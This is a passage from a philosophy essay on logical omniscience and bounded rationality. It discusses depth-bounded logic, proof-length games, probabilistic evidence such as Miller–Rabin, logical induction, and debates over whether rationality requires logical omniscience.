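*An Informational View of Classical Logic* (D'Agostino 2015) calls information that a reasoner holds and can use *actual*, and information she merely supposes *virtual*. For her, a sentence has one of three values: she holds that it is true, she holds that it is false, or she holds neither.

The values of a compound sentence's parts do not always determine its value. In an example D'Agostino takes from W. V. O. Quine, someone who does not know whether an animal is a mouse or whether it is a chipmunk may still deny that it is both. She may have no view about whether it is a mouse and in the kitchen. So if she has no information about A or about B, "A and B" may be false or undecided for her, and "A or B" may be true or undecided.

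The free rules are the steps that hold whatever the undecided values turn out to be.

| | Rules that use the connective | Rules that introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| and | A ∧ B gives A; ¬(A ∧ B) and A give ¬B | A and B give A ∧ B; ¬A gives ¬(A ∧ B) |
| or | A ∨ B and ¬A give B; ¬(A ∨ B) gives ¬A | A gives A ∨ B; ¬A and ¬B give ¬(A ∨ B) |
| if … then | A → B and A give B; A → B and ¬B give ¬A; ¬(A → B) gives A, and also ¬B | ¬A gives A → B; B gives A → B; A and ¬B give ¬(A → B) |
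| not | ¬¬A gives A | A gives ¬¬A |

The rules for "and" and "or" also apply with A and B swapped, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A conclusion has *depth 0* if it follows from the premises by these rules alone. For example, "p or q" and "not p" give q in one step. This step is also valid under the three values, because if p is false, "p or q" can be true only if q is true. Nora's conclusion that the vote moves to March also has depth 0, and so does the conclusion of a chain of a thousand conditionals.

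The free rules omit some inferences that look just as easy as the ones they allow. They allow the step from "p and q" to "q and p", but not from "p or q" to "q or p", because building "q or p" requires information about p or q separately, and someone who holds only "p or q" has none. They also prove no tautologies, not even "p or not p", since every rule needs a premise.

### Splitting into cases

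To go beyond depth 0, a reasoner splits on a sentence A, supposing A in one case and "not A" in the other. A conclusion has depth at most k + 1 if, for some A, it follows at depth k in both cases. The depth of a proof is therefore the largest number of suppositions in force at once, and a proof of depth k has at most 2ᵏ cases.

Take the premises "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". No free proof leads from them to r. If the reasoner has no information about p, q or r, the tables still allow her to hold all three premises, so holding them does not guarantee that she holds r. But one split on p is enough:

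- Suppose p. With "if p then r", this gives r.
- Suppose not p. With "p or q", this gives q, and "if q then r" then gives r.

Each step is an instance of a rule in the table, so the conclusion has depth 1. Depth and number of steps can rank inferences quite differently:

| Inference | Depth | Free steps in one such proof |
|---|---|---|
| from p ∨ q and ¬p to q | 0 | 1 |
| from Nora's four statements to the March vote | 0 | 3 |
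| from p₁ to p₁₀₀₁ through a thousand conditionals | 0 | 1,000 |
| to p ∨ ¬p from no premises | 1 | 2 |
| from p ∨ q to q ∨ p | 1 | 3 |
| from p → q to ¬q → ¬p | 1 | 3 |
| from p ∨ q, p → r and q → r to r | 1 | 3 |

The puzzle about Anne supports the idea that suppositions are hard, but it is only one puzzle, and other inferences of depth 1 are easy. Hardly anyone would hesitate over swapping the sides of "p or q", or over concluding r when it follows from each of two stated alternatives. In those inferences, the premises suggest which cases to consider. The puzzle doesn't include whether Anne is married, so the reasoner has to think of considering both cases. Depth measures how many splits a proof needs, not how hard they are to think of, which was also the difficulty in Field's example of Russell's argument.

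Depth also depends on which sentences the reasoner is allowed to split on. D'Agostino shows how to replace a split on "B or C" with a split on B and then one on C, but this can make the proof one level deeper. The same conclusion may therefore have a greater depth if the reasoner is allowed to split only on single letters.

### The work at a fixed depth

An algorithm can test for depth 0 by listing the premises, the conclusion and all their parts. It marks the premises as true, then marks each other part true or false once a free rule determines its value. If the marks contradict each other, everything follows. Otherwise the conclusion follows if it ends up marked true. D'Agostino and colleagues prove that whenever a free proof exists, the algorithm finds the answer without considering any other formulas. Since it processes each part only once, the work grows no faster than n², where n is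 the number of symbols in the problem.

If splits are also limited to parts of the premises and conclusion, testing for depth k takes time at most proportional to nᵏ⁺², which is polynomial for any fixed k. Each additional level multiplies the work by roughly the number of sentences available to split on. As k grows without limit, the relation becomes classical propositional entailment. A problem with m letters never has depth greater than m, because the reasoner can split on every letter in turn. Each case then corresponds to a row of the truth table, which the reasoner can evaluate using the free rules.

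No fixed depth is likely to be enough for every tautology, since P would then equal NP. In practice, one can often prove a lot with only a few levels. D'Agostino and colleagues point to Stålmarck's method, a patented algorithm for checking tautologies that also delays splitting for as long as possible. Engineers have used it to verify critical properties of industrial systems.

### Which versions are transitive

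Entailment at depth 0 is transitive, because two proofs without splits, placed end to end, make another proof without splits. At greater depths, transitivity depends on whether the reasoner may close one split before starting the next.

Suppose Nora knows that there is a strike or a flood, and that Ann will miss the meeting in either case. She also knows that Bob or Carol is ill, and that the committee will lack a quorum if Ann misses the meeting and either Bob or Carol is ill. Nora can infer that Ann will miss the meeting by splitting on whether there is a strike. She can then infer that there will be no quorum by splitting on whether Bob is ill.

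D'Agostino and colleagues define a *weak* relation, in which a proof is a single tree of cases. Nora must then make the split about Bob inside the split about the strike, so her conclusion has depth 2. The weak relation is not transitive in general, but if B follows at depth j, and C follows at depth k once B is added to the premises, then C follows from the original premises at depth at most j + k. This assumes that the combined proof may use all the splits in the separate ones. The rule resembles the triangle inequality for steps.

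In their *strong* relation, Nora can close the split about the strike, write down that Ann will miss the meeting, and begin again. Only nesting counts, so her conclusion has depth 1. If intermediate conclusions and splits must both be parts of the premises or the final conclusion, testing for strong depth k takes time at most proportional to n²ᵏ⁺². Ignoring constant factors, these are the bounds for a problem with 100 symbols:

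| Depth | Weak relation | Strong relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 10 | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

Even this strong relation is not fully transitive. The paper gives six premises from which one split yields "A or B" and another then yields C. The reasoner may not write down "A or B" as an intermediate conclusion, because it is not part of any premise or of C, and the paper reports that C has no other proof of depth 1. The strong relation does become transitive if intermediate conclusions may be any formulas built from the letters in the problem.

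### Transitivity without collapse

The collapse does not occur at depth 0 because it assumes that the rules are complete, and the free rules are not. Even if Nora's beliefs are closed under the free rules, she can believe "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r" without believing r, since none of those rules lets her suppose p and later withdraw the supposition. Adding a rule for splits would make the rules complete, but the collapse also requires every application of a rule to be easy, and this measure does not count splits as easy.

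This defence works at depth 0 but is fragile at greater depths. D'Agostino and colleagues prove that if a reasoner may split on any formula and write down any intermediate conclusion, strong depth 1 already covers all of classical propositional logic. The proof uses axioms such as the three patterns in the earlier version of the collapse. For example, the negation of A → (B → A) gives A and ¬(B → A), and the latter gives ¬A, a contradiction. Splitting on the axiom therefore proves it, because one case contains the axiom and the other is contradictory. Every axiom has depth 1, modus ponens adds no depth, and transitivity lets the reasoner use any number of axioms without increasing the depth.

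The argument requires only splits on the sentence being proved. So any transitive relation that includes the free rules and allows this split at depth 1 is full classical logic. This is a problem for the paper's conjecture that there is a tractable, transitive relation that allows splits on any part of the premises or conclusion, because such a relation would imply that P equals NP.

This argument does not apply to a transitive version that allows splits only on single letters, but that version is not invariant under substitution. For example, "p or not p" has depth 1, but "A or not A" may have a greater depth if A is a complex formula. Because this version allows infinitely many intermediate conclusions, the general proof of tractability does not cover it.

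Closure at depth 1 also brings back omniscience, even if the relation is not transitive. If Nora had to believe every depth-1 consequence of her beliefs, and could split on the conclusion, she would have to believe every instance of the three axiom patterns. Closure under modus ponens would then require her to believe everything that follows from her beliefs. A defender can therefore require beliefs to be closed at depth 0, but at greater depths has to describe what an agent can infer, as Bjerring and Skipper do with steps.

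### Levels of belief

Computer scientists working on knowledge representation have developed a closely related approach. In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) define a series of *levels of belief*. A sentence is at level k if an agent who is asked about it can confirm it by nesting case splits at most k deep. The logic describes what she would believe if she made that effort, but not how much effort a situation deserves, which would need a separate mechanism.

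Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, study a version in which a split considers every value that something might have, not just true and false. An agent who knows that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is the father is rich, can conclude at level 1 that Frank or Fred is rich by splitting on who Sally's father is. The conclusion follows if he is Frank or if he is Fred, and any other father contradicts what the agent knows. This logic treats a simple disjunction as an unordered set, so swapping its sides requires no reasoning, as seems to be true for people. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper that support the hypothesis that reasoning at low levels takes little computation but is sufficient for many ordinary problems.

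For any fixed level, deciding whether an agent believes something takes polynomial time. If the level is part of the input, and the number of things to split on is unlimited, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and coNP, and most specialists think it is larger than either. Deciding what follows by unlimited classical reasoning in this language is only in coNP, so limiting the agent's reasoning can make it harder to work out what she believes.

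This is because a reasoner with a limited number of splits has to choose them carefully. Suppose that if f is true, h follows from g₂ and also from not-g₂, while if f is false, h follows from g₁ and also from not-g₁. Two levels are enough if she splits on f first, then on g₂ where f is true and on g₁ where f is false. If she splits on g₁ and then on f, she fails, because the case where g₁ and f are both true still leaves g₂ open. To find out whether k levels are enough, one has to find a first split that works for each of its values, then a further split for each of those values, and so on. With unlimited splits she can split on everything, so she doesn't need to plan.

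This result does not harm the proposal for levels such as 1 or 2. A standard that allowed the level to grow with the problem would be harder to apply, because deciding whether a reasoner should have recognised an entailment might be a harder problem than deciding whether the entailment holds.

### Depth and degrees of belief

The probability axioms require P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A entails B, and Baldi and Hosni object that the deduction from A to B may be very hard to find. One response is to apply this rule only to entailments of limited depth. That works for depth 0, because a chain of depth-0 entailments never leads beyond depth 0. It fails for depth 1 if splits on any part of the conclusion are allowed, because a chain can start from A, add one axiom at a time to a growing conjunction, and so reach any classical consequence of A.

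Baldi and Hosni make a larger change by giving each depth its own belief function, Bₖ. They represent suppositions as a tree that starts from the information the agent holds. Each deeper level splits at least one of the latest branches into a case where some sentence is true and a case where it is false. Even if A and B exclude each other, Bₖ(A or B) need not equal Bₖ(A) + Bₖ(B). Baldi and Hosni prove that such a series can approximate any probability function, and give conditions under which a series converges to a probability function. Under further restrictions, the main reasoning tasks at each depth are tractable.

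They also want these functions to distinguish knowledge from ignorance. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in an unknown proportion. The usual argument from symmetry gives each colour a probability of one third, although only the figure for red reflects what the agent knows. A non-additive function allows her to be two-thirds confident that a ball drawn from the urn is yellow or green without dividing that confidence between the two colours. It is less clear why greater depth should remove this freedom, as it does in the limit, since an agent who considers more cases becomes better at logic but learns nothing about how many balls are yellow.

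### Omniscience about a weaker logic

An agent whose beliefs are closed at depth 0 believes p₁₀₀₁ as soon as she believes p₁ and the thousand conditionals, and the same would hold for a chain of a million. Critics can say that she is still logically omniscient with respect to a weaker logic, as is an agent modelled with impossible worlds that obey such a logic. D'Agostino grants that people may miss even easy consequences of their assumptions, and that steps which add no depth still use resources, but he sets both points aside.

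He replies that depth 0 describes information the agent has in practice. She can use it because she understands the logical words and has a feasible procedure for extracting it, even if she has not yet done so. Having information in this sense is closer to what Dogramaci calls being in a position to know than to having drawn the conclusion.

The free chains are also less demanding than they look. The test for depth 0 marks each part of the problem at most once, so a free chain can be long only if the premises and conclusion are long too. No known proof system guarantees this for classical logic, and choosing a weaker logic would not by itself guarantee it either. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas note in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites* that three well-known logics weaker than classical logic are as hard as any problem in coNP. Artemov and Kuznets would presumably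 accept the defence, because the work at depth 0 is feasible.

D'Agostino adds that depth applies to a single proof, so his measure avoids the objection that complexity makes sense only for infinite families of questions. Tractability follows from the distinction between actual and virtual information and is not part of its definition. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas describe the approach as first characterising a tractable logic at depth 0, then building a hierarchy above it that can be matched to more and less capable agents. The approach began with propositional logic. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines a similar hierarchy for reasoning with "all" and "some".

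These replies show that depth 0 is feasible for a computer with time to spare, but not that every free inference is easy for a person. If n counts the symbols in everything Nora believes, even n² steps may be far more than she can manage before the meeting. If someone on the telephone gives her one second to say what happens to the vote, the inference still has depth 0. To excuse her, we would have to set one limit on depth and another on the number of free steps.

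## Confidence and incoherence without a proof in hand

Nora had never worked through the proof that links her four statements to a March vote, but a colleague could have shown with a few questions that her opinions were incoherent. Pudlák and Buss (1995) used this kind of questioning in *How To Lie Without Being (Easily) Convicted and Lengths of Proofs* to study how long proofs must be.

Their game has two players. A liar claims to know a truth assignment that makes some tautology false. A questioner asks him whether particular formulas are true under his assignment, choosing each question based on his earlier answers, and he must say yes or no. She convicts him when his answers violate the truth table of a single connective, for example when he affirms "A or B" after denying A and denying B. Ben-Sasson and Harsha (2010), in *Lower Bounds for Bounded Depth Frege Proofs via Pudlák-Buss Games*,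 call this an *immediate contradiction*. Affirming A and denying ¬¬A is not an immediate contradiction, because two negations separate the formulas. But if she asks about ¬A, either answer produces one.

In Pudlák's game about pigeons, the prosecutor could ask only whether a particular pigeon was in a particular hole. Here the questioner may ask about any formula, which makes her much more powerful. Suppose the liar affirms p₀ and each of the 1,024 conditionals p₀ → p₁, p₁ → p₂, …, p₁₀₂₃ → p₁₀₂₄, but denies p₁₀₂₄. She asks about p₅₁₂. If he affirms it, his answers must conflict somewhere between p₅₁₂ and p₁₀₂₄, and if he denies it, somewhere between p₀ and p₅₁₂. Each further question halves the remaining stretch, so after ten questions only one conditional is left, and he has affirmed both it and its antecedent but denied its consequent. A direct derivation of p₁₀₂₄, by contrast, takes 1,024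 uses of modus ponens.

The same method works for any textbook-style proof. Ben-Sasson and Harsha's questioner asks the liar whether the first i lines are all true, and uses binary search to find an i where he accepts the first i lines together but rejects the first i + 1. Line i + 1 is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so she can convict him with a fixed number of extra questions. If the proof has size S, she needs about log₂ S questions. Conversely, a strategy that always convicts him within r questions yields a textbook-style proof of size roughly 2ʳ, so the number of questions she needs is proportional to the logarithm of proof length.

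A liar can last much longer if the questions have to be simple. Ben-Sasson and Harsha consider a questioner who may use only formulas in which "or" and "not" alternate at most a fixed number of times. Suppose the liar claims that n + 1 pigeons are in n holes with no two sharing. Each answer commits him to the places of only a few pigeons, and because n holes have room for n pigeons, he can avoid contradicting himself for a long time. The number of questions needed to catch him grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. With no restriction on the formulas, the questioner can use Buss's counting proof to catch him in about 20 log₂ n questions, or about 200 for a thousand holes, ignoring constants.

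### What questioning can expose

If someone has a firm yes or no for every statement in a short proof, a questioner who knows the proof can quickly expose any conflict in those answers. She needs to know the proof because the ten halving questions depend on the order of the chain. If the 1,024 conditionals were scattered among a million irrelevant ones, she would have to find the chain first. The questions can also be long, since asking whether the first half of a proof is true means reading out half the proof.

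Counting questions would be a poor substitute for counting steps, because taking the logarithm makes very large differences in the number of steps look small. The questioner can always convict the liar by asking about every letter and every part of the tautology. The number of questions needed is therefore at most roughly the size of the formula, even if every proof of it is exponentially long.

Unlike real people, the liar also may not answer "I don't know". If he could say that about p₅₁₂, the questioner would not know which half to search. Degrees of belief would also help him. Suppose he is certain of all 1,024 conditionals, has credence 0.9 in p₀ and has credence 0.1 in p₁₀₂₄. His credence can fall by less than 0.001 at each link, and halving will only find a fall of that size. He still violates the requirement that credence never fall across an easy step, but no single fall looks like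 much of a mistake. The game is therefore harder on people who hold definite opinions than on those who suspend judgement or spread their doubt over many steps.

### Evidence that a number is prime

People can also become confident of a logical fact without a proof of it. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, gives strong evidence that a large number is prime. The test takes an odd number n, where n − 1 = 2ˢ × d and d is odd, and a random number a from 1 to n − 1. It computes the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n, then squares it up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder after each squaring. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1, so if neither happens, n is composite.

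Stalnaker's number, n = 1591, is 43 × 37, and n − 1 is 2 × 795. With a = 2, dividing 2⁷⁹⁵ by 1591 leaves a remainder of 156. If 1591 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 1590, so the calculation shows that 1591 is composite without revealing its factors.

A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. For 1591, only 18 of the 1,590 choices let it pass. The probability that a composite number passes 20 independent rounds is therefore at most 4⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

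This is the probability that a composite number passes. The probability that a number that has passed is composite is different, because it also depends on how common primes are. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, mentions the prime number theorem as a source of such probabilities. The theorem implies that about one in 345 odd 300-digit numbers is prime. If a randomly chosen odd 300-digit number passes 20 rounds, the probability that it is composite is at most about 3 in 10 billion.

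The record of the 20 rounds is not a proof, since a composite number could also pass them all. It is evidence only for someone who has reason to think the choices of a were random, and whether they were is an empirical question rather than an arithmetical one. An opponent who knew the choices in advance might be able to supply a composite number that passes.

A long proof can leave more doubt than the test does. Suppose a careful reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a mistake at each line. Her chance of missing at least one is about 0.1 per cent over ten lines, but nearly 10 per cent over a thousand. A proof's length therefore affects how confident she should be even after reading it.

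On the orthodox view, nobody who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic may have any of these intermediate credences. Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* avoids this by assigning probabilities over a limited set of sentences. A set can contain "n is prime" without containing the lines of a proof, and then the axioms need not push the probability to 1. They would do so again if those lines were added and credences had to respect each step between them. The choice of set therefore has some of the same effect as a limit on proof length, but it reflects which sentences a reasoner is considering, not how many steps she can take.

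### One sentence or a whole class

Unlike the Miller–Rabin test, most evidence for unproved mathematical statements has no proved limit on its error rate. MacFie quotes an example of Gödel's, the statement that for every n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the n-th and n²-th digits of π. Gödel thought its probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger n. George Boolos wondered how anyone would work out for which n the probability exceeds 0.999.

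Gottlob Frege thought induction was poorly suited to mathematics because numbers lack the uniformity that makes it reliable elsewhere. The formula n² + n + 41 illustrates his worry. It gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

MacFie argues that we can't judge a credence by looking at a single statement, because the best credence is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a program could have that answer built in. The same problem arose in measuring how much computation it takes to find a single proof. He therefore assesses methods that assign a credence to every question in a class. The best method within a given limit on computation is the one with the best average score on questions drawn from a given distribution.

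One way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so that lower scores are better. Consider the question whether a digit of π is a 7, for digits too remote to compute. If one in ten of them is a 7 and a reasoner cannot tell which, these are her average scores:

| Credence she always gives | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

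A credence of 0.1 is best, although the axioms of arithmetic settle every digit. An omniscient reasoner would score 0.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with a probability above 0.99999. MacFie replies that any such number would be partly subjective, because it depends on which class of questions the conjecture is grouped with, and nothing determines which of its many classes to use.

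### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) judge a reasoner by how she does over an endless series of sentences. They treat her credences as prices, which she revises every day. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.9 means that she will buy or sell a share for 90 cents. A *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters, so the day on which a theorem first appears is the length of its shortest proof.

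A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. It *exploits* the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings over time have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are the values the holdings would have under each assignment of truth values that respects the logical connectives and makes all the theorems published so far true.

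A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some computable procedure produces prices that meet the criterion. These traders have a principled time limit, which Hacking's betting opponent lacked, but it restricts only how their computing time grows.

One consequence concerns lists of theorems. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be theorems that a program can write out efficiently, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the reasoner's credence in the n-th theorem on day n. Then

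Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the proof. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n were 90 cents or less for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the theorem to appear on the published list, collect at least 10 cents in profit and start again. Its profits would grow without limit, so it would exploit the reasoner.

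A reasoner may become confident in a statement long before its proof appears. Suppose a program takes 2ⁿ steps on input n and always outputs an even number, and the only way to prove this for a given n is to write out the whole run. Let φₙ be the statement that the program's output on n is even. φₙ is easy to write down, but its proof has at least 2ⁿ characters, so the proof of φ₅₀ would take more than 10¹⁵ days to appear. Yet the reasoner's credence in φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

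They also describe a reasoner who gives every sentence credence 0 until its proof appears and credence 1 from then on. In the limit she is certain of all the theorems and nothing else. But a trader could buy shares in φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on from her for nothing and collect a dollar for each when its proof arrived. So by this criterion, a reasoner who always waits for a proof before becoming confident is irrational in the long run.

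The criterion does not set a deadline for any particular sentence. A reasoner who meets it will still meet it if we change her prices on finitely many days, so she could have credence 0 in "2 + 2 = 4" for the first million days. The theorem about lists does not set a deadline either, because a given theorem may be fifth on one list and millionth on another. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with "poor convergence bounds", and that their procedure uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to work on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticises the theory for giving no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

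### Learning which bets to take

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach from credences to choices. Suppose an agent faces a choice like the one in Hacking's example. She can take either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π. If she cannot predict the digit better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

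Their agent faces an endless series of such choices. In each round she picks an option and estimates her reward. She also considers a set of *hypotheses*, efficient rules that each recommend an option and promise a reward. She counts as rational if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates do not exceed her actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than she estimates in infinitely many rounds, she has repeatedly tested it by following its advice, and its rewards in those tests have fallen short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

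Suppose that in round t she can take a guaranteed amount xₜ or bet on a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed amount and promises exactly xₜ. That promise is always accurate, so from some round onwards her estimate must be at least xₜ. Other hypotheses always recommend the bet and promise slightly less than 1/2. If she can't predict the digits, the bet returns more than that on average when she tests these hypotheses, so in the limit her estimate must also be at least 1/2. Since she may not overestimate, she has to earn the larger of xₜ and 1/2 on average, which requires almost always betting when xₜ is below 1/2 and taking the guaranteed amount when it is above.

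Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses she considers, though under mild conditions the same amount is not enough. They also prove that if in each round she can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, her long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees. This protects her from Dutch books in the long run, as long as she can efficiently identify the safe option.

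She may still bet badly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could in practice determine the odds at which we should bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent learns to handle a series of problems, so her rationality does not depend on any single bet.

### Where proof cost still matters

A reasoner can be rationally confident of something without having a proof within reach, so the proposal to excuse reasoners from recognising entailments that lack short proofs needs a qualification. Suppose every proof that a 300-digit number is prime exceeds Nora's limit, but she has just watched the number pass 20 random rounds of the Miller–Rabin test. If she still gives it only a 1 in 345 chance of being prime, she is ignoring strong evidence. Defenders of the proposal can accept this and say that a limit on proofs determines what she should conclude by deduction alone. Her overall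 confidence should also depend on tests, patterns and what other people tell her.

Certainty is more closely tied to proof. Twenty rounds of the test leave a small doubt, and so would two hundred. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a theory does not prove a sentence, a reasoner who meets their criterion for that theory never becomes certain of it, even in the limit. Since people make mistakes in long proofs, a short proof justifies more confidence than a long one.

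Proof complexity matters most when a person's attitudes conflict. A reasoner could meet the logical induction criterion and still have Nora's conflicting credences about the vote on any given day, and there is no long series of similar cases to correct them. The objection to her credences therefore rests on the three-step proof.

A short refutation can also override a large amount of favourable evidence. Someone who has checked the formula n² + n + 41 for every n from 0 to 39 has some reason to expect that it always gives a prime. But setting n = 41 gives 41² + 41 + 41, which is obviously divisible by 41. If she can be expected to think of trying 41, the forty successful cases do not justify her remaining confident.

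## Whether proof cost can ground a rational requirement

Nora's credences about the March vote conflict, and a proof of three steps is enough to show it. If she is at fault because the proof is so short, then proof cost does more than describe which inferences are easy. It makes some of them rationally required. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Rationality does not require anything that an agent's resources put out of her reach.
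2. The cost of a proof measures whether her resources put an entailment out of her reach.
3. So rationality requires her to recognise exactly those entailments whose cost is within her budget.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They imply that she need not recognise entailments that are hard to prove, but not that she must recognise those that are easy to prove. Omar, who read about the committee in a newspaper, could easily work out what happens to the vote, but he has no reason to. A defender can fix this by adding Harman's condition that the reasoner has, or ought to have, an interest in the question.

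The amended conclusion can still mean three things: that proof cost correlates with what we can expect of a reasoner, that it is evidence of it, or that it explains it. The distance a dinner guest has travelled could be related to her having an excuse for being late in the same three ways. Guests who travel farther may have an excuse more often. A host who learns that a guest came 200 miles may have some reason to think she has an excuse. Or the guest may have an excuse because she came so far. Proof cost can ground a requirement, meaning that it makes the requirement hold, only if the claim about explanation is true.

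### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers reject the first premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that treat cognitive limits as irrelevant to norms from theories that try to accommodate those limits. David Christensen (in a 2004 book) and Smithies (in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, 2015) hold that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, even though no human could achieve it.

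Smithies argues that a requirement can still apply to someone who cannot meet it. People with Capgras delusion cannot help believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but the belief is still irrational. If one rational requirement can apply to a person who cannot meet it, he sees no reason why another could not apply to everyone, even if no one can meet it. Christensen makes a similar point, writing that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". He gives the example of chess, where even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal play.

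Richard Foley had objected that it would also be ideal to know every empirical fact, yet nobody thinks ignorance of such facts is always irrational. Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a demon that controls how things seem. If the demon makes someone see a table that is not there, her belief in the table is mistaken but rational. If it makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality. Smithies explains that experience justifies beliefs about tables, whereas logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic. He concludes that everyone has conclusive justification for every logical truth, including those nobody has proved.

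But his examples are all elementary mistakes. Suppose instead that the demon makes a subtly faulty 10,000-line proof look correct. Someone who checks it carefully and accepts its conclusion does not seem irrational in the way someone who believes contradictions does. The obvious difference is that her mistake is much harder to detect, so intuitions about the demon may support a limit on proof cost at least as well as they support omniscience.

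Smithies can agree that she has done nothing unreasonable by ordinary standards, which he distinguishes from ideal ones. He uses Christensen's example of someone who has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. This person should not bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is favourable only if the chance of an error is below about one in six million. Ideal standards require her to accept the bet, but ordinary standards require her to refuse it. On Smithies's account, ordinary standards require the option that ideal standards rank highest among those a person can take on the basis of good enough reasoning.

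A reasoner whose credences are closer to the ideal ones does not necessarily do better by these standards. Smithies imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 "anti-theorems", so complicated that a reasoner can do no better than chance at telling them apart. She should have a credence of 0.5 in each. If she guessed and got lucky, her credences would be closer to the ideal values of 1 for the theorems and 0 for the anti-theorems, but her reasoning would be worse.

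The disagreement about the first premise is therefore narrower than it looks. Smithies allows a sense of "ought" that is tied to praise and blame and depends on what people can do. The proposal about proof cost relies on this sense, because it concerns which entailments a reasoner may miss without fault. Proof cost could even help decide which options Smithies's ordinary standards should exclude.

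Dogramaci denies that omniscience is even an ideal of rationality. He separates two meanings of "ideal". In the first, a theory idealises by ignoring limits, as a physics calculation ignores friction, but this only makes the theory easier to work with. In the second, an ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality perfectly. He sees no reason why such a person would need unlimited memory or speed, since "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. Nor is anyone required to count the jellybeans in every jar, however good they are at counting.

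Dogramaci also rejects the comparison with chess. A chess player has to make some move on each turn, whereas a believer may form no opinion at all. Even if everyone has justification to believe every logical truth, that justification may only permit the belief, not require it. This reply works well for people who have no view on a question, but less well for those who do. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a number theorist with a credence of 0.9 in it had already formed an opinion, and by Christensen's standard it was a bad one. To defend her, Dogramaci has to claim that she was not in a position to know the theorem, and that claim rests on how difficult it was to prove.

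*Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that omniscience can conflict with another requirement, to proportion one's beliefs to the evidence. Suppose someone never makes logical mistakes but has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes bad proofs look good. She would be dogmatic to remain certain of everything she has proved. Smithies would say that she still has her justification, but the evidence prevents her from using it properly. If the paper is right, omniscience is not always ideal even for a reasoner with unlimited resources.

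### Feasible inferences

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) defends the first premise by considering what it takes to have beliefs. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes can predict this only because his opponent will put together beliefs about smoke, fire and photographs. Nobody could predict behaviour from beliefs if having them involved no ability to draw inferences, but if it involved drawing every useful inference, no human being would have any beliefs. Cherniak concludes that a believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her.

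This is a minimum for having beliefs, and Cherniak thinks rationality requires more. In his view, a person must make all and only the feasible sound inferences that, according to her own beliefs, would tend to satisfy her desires. This closely resembles the amended conclusion of the argument about proof cost, with feasibility in place of cost. A person is not less rational for failing to make an inference that would take until the heat death of the universe.

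Whether an inference is feasible depends partly on its form. Cherniak expects people to find it much easier to infer a conditional's contrapositive than to infer "If everyone resigns, everyone will be out of work" from "There is someone whose resignation would put everyone out of work." As Solaki reports in *Rule-based Reasoners in Epistemic Logic*, Cherniak proposed ranking inferences by difficulty, based on both the rule and the complexity of the sentences.

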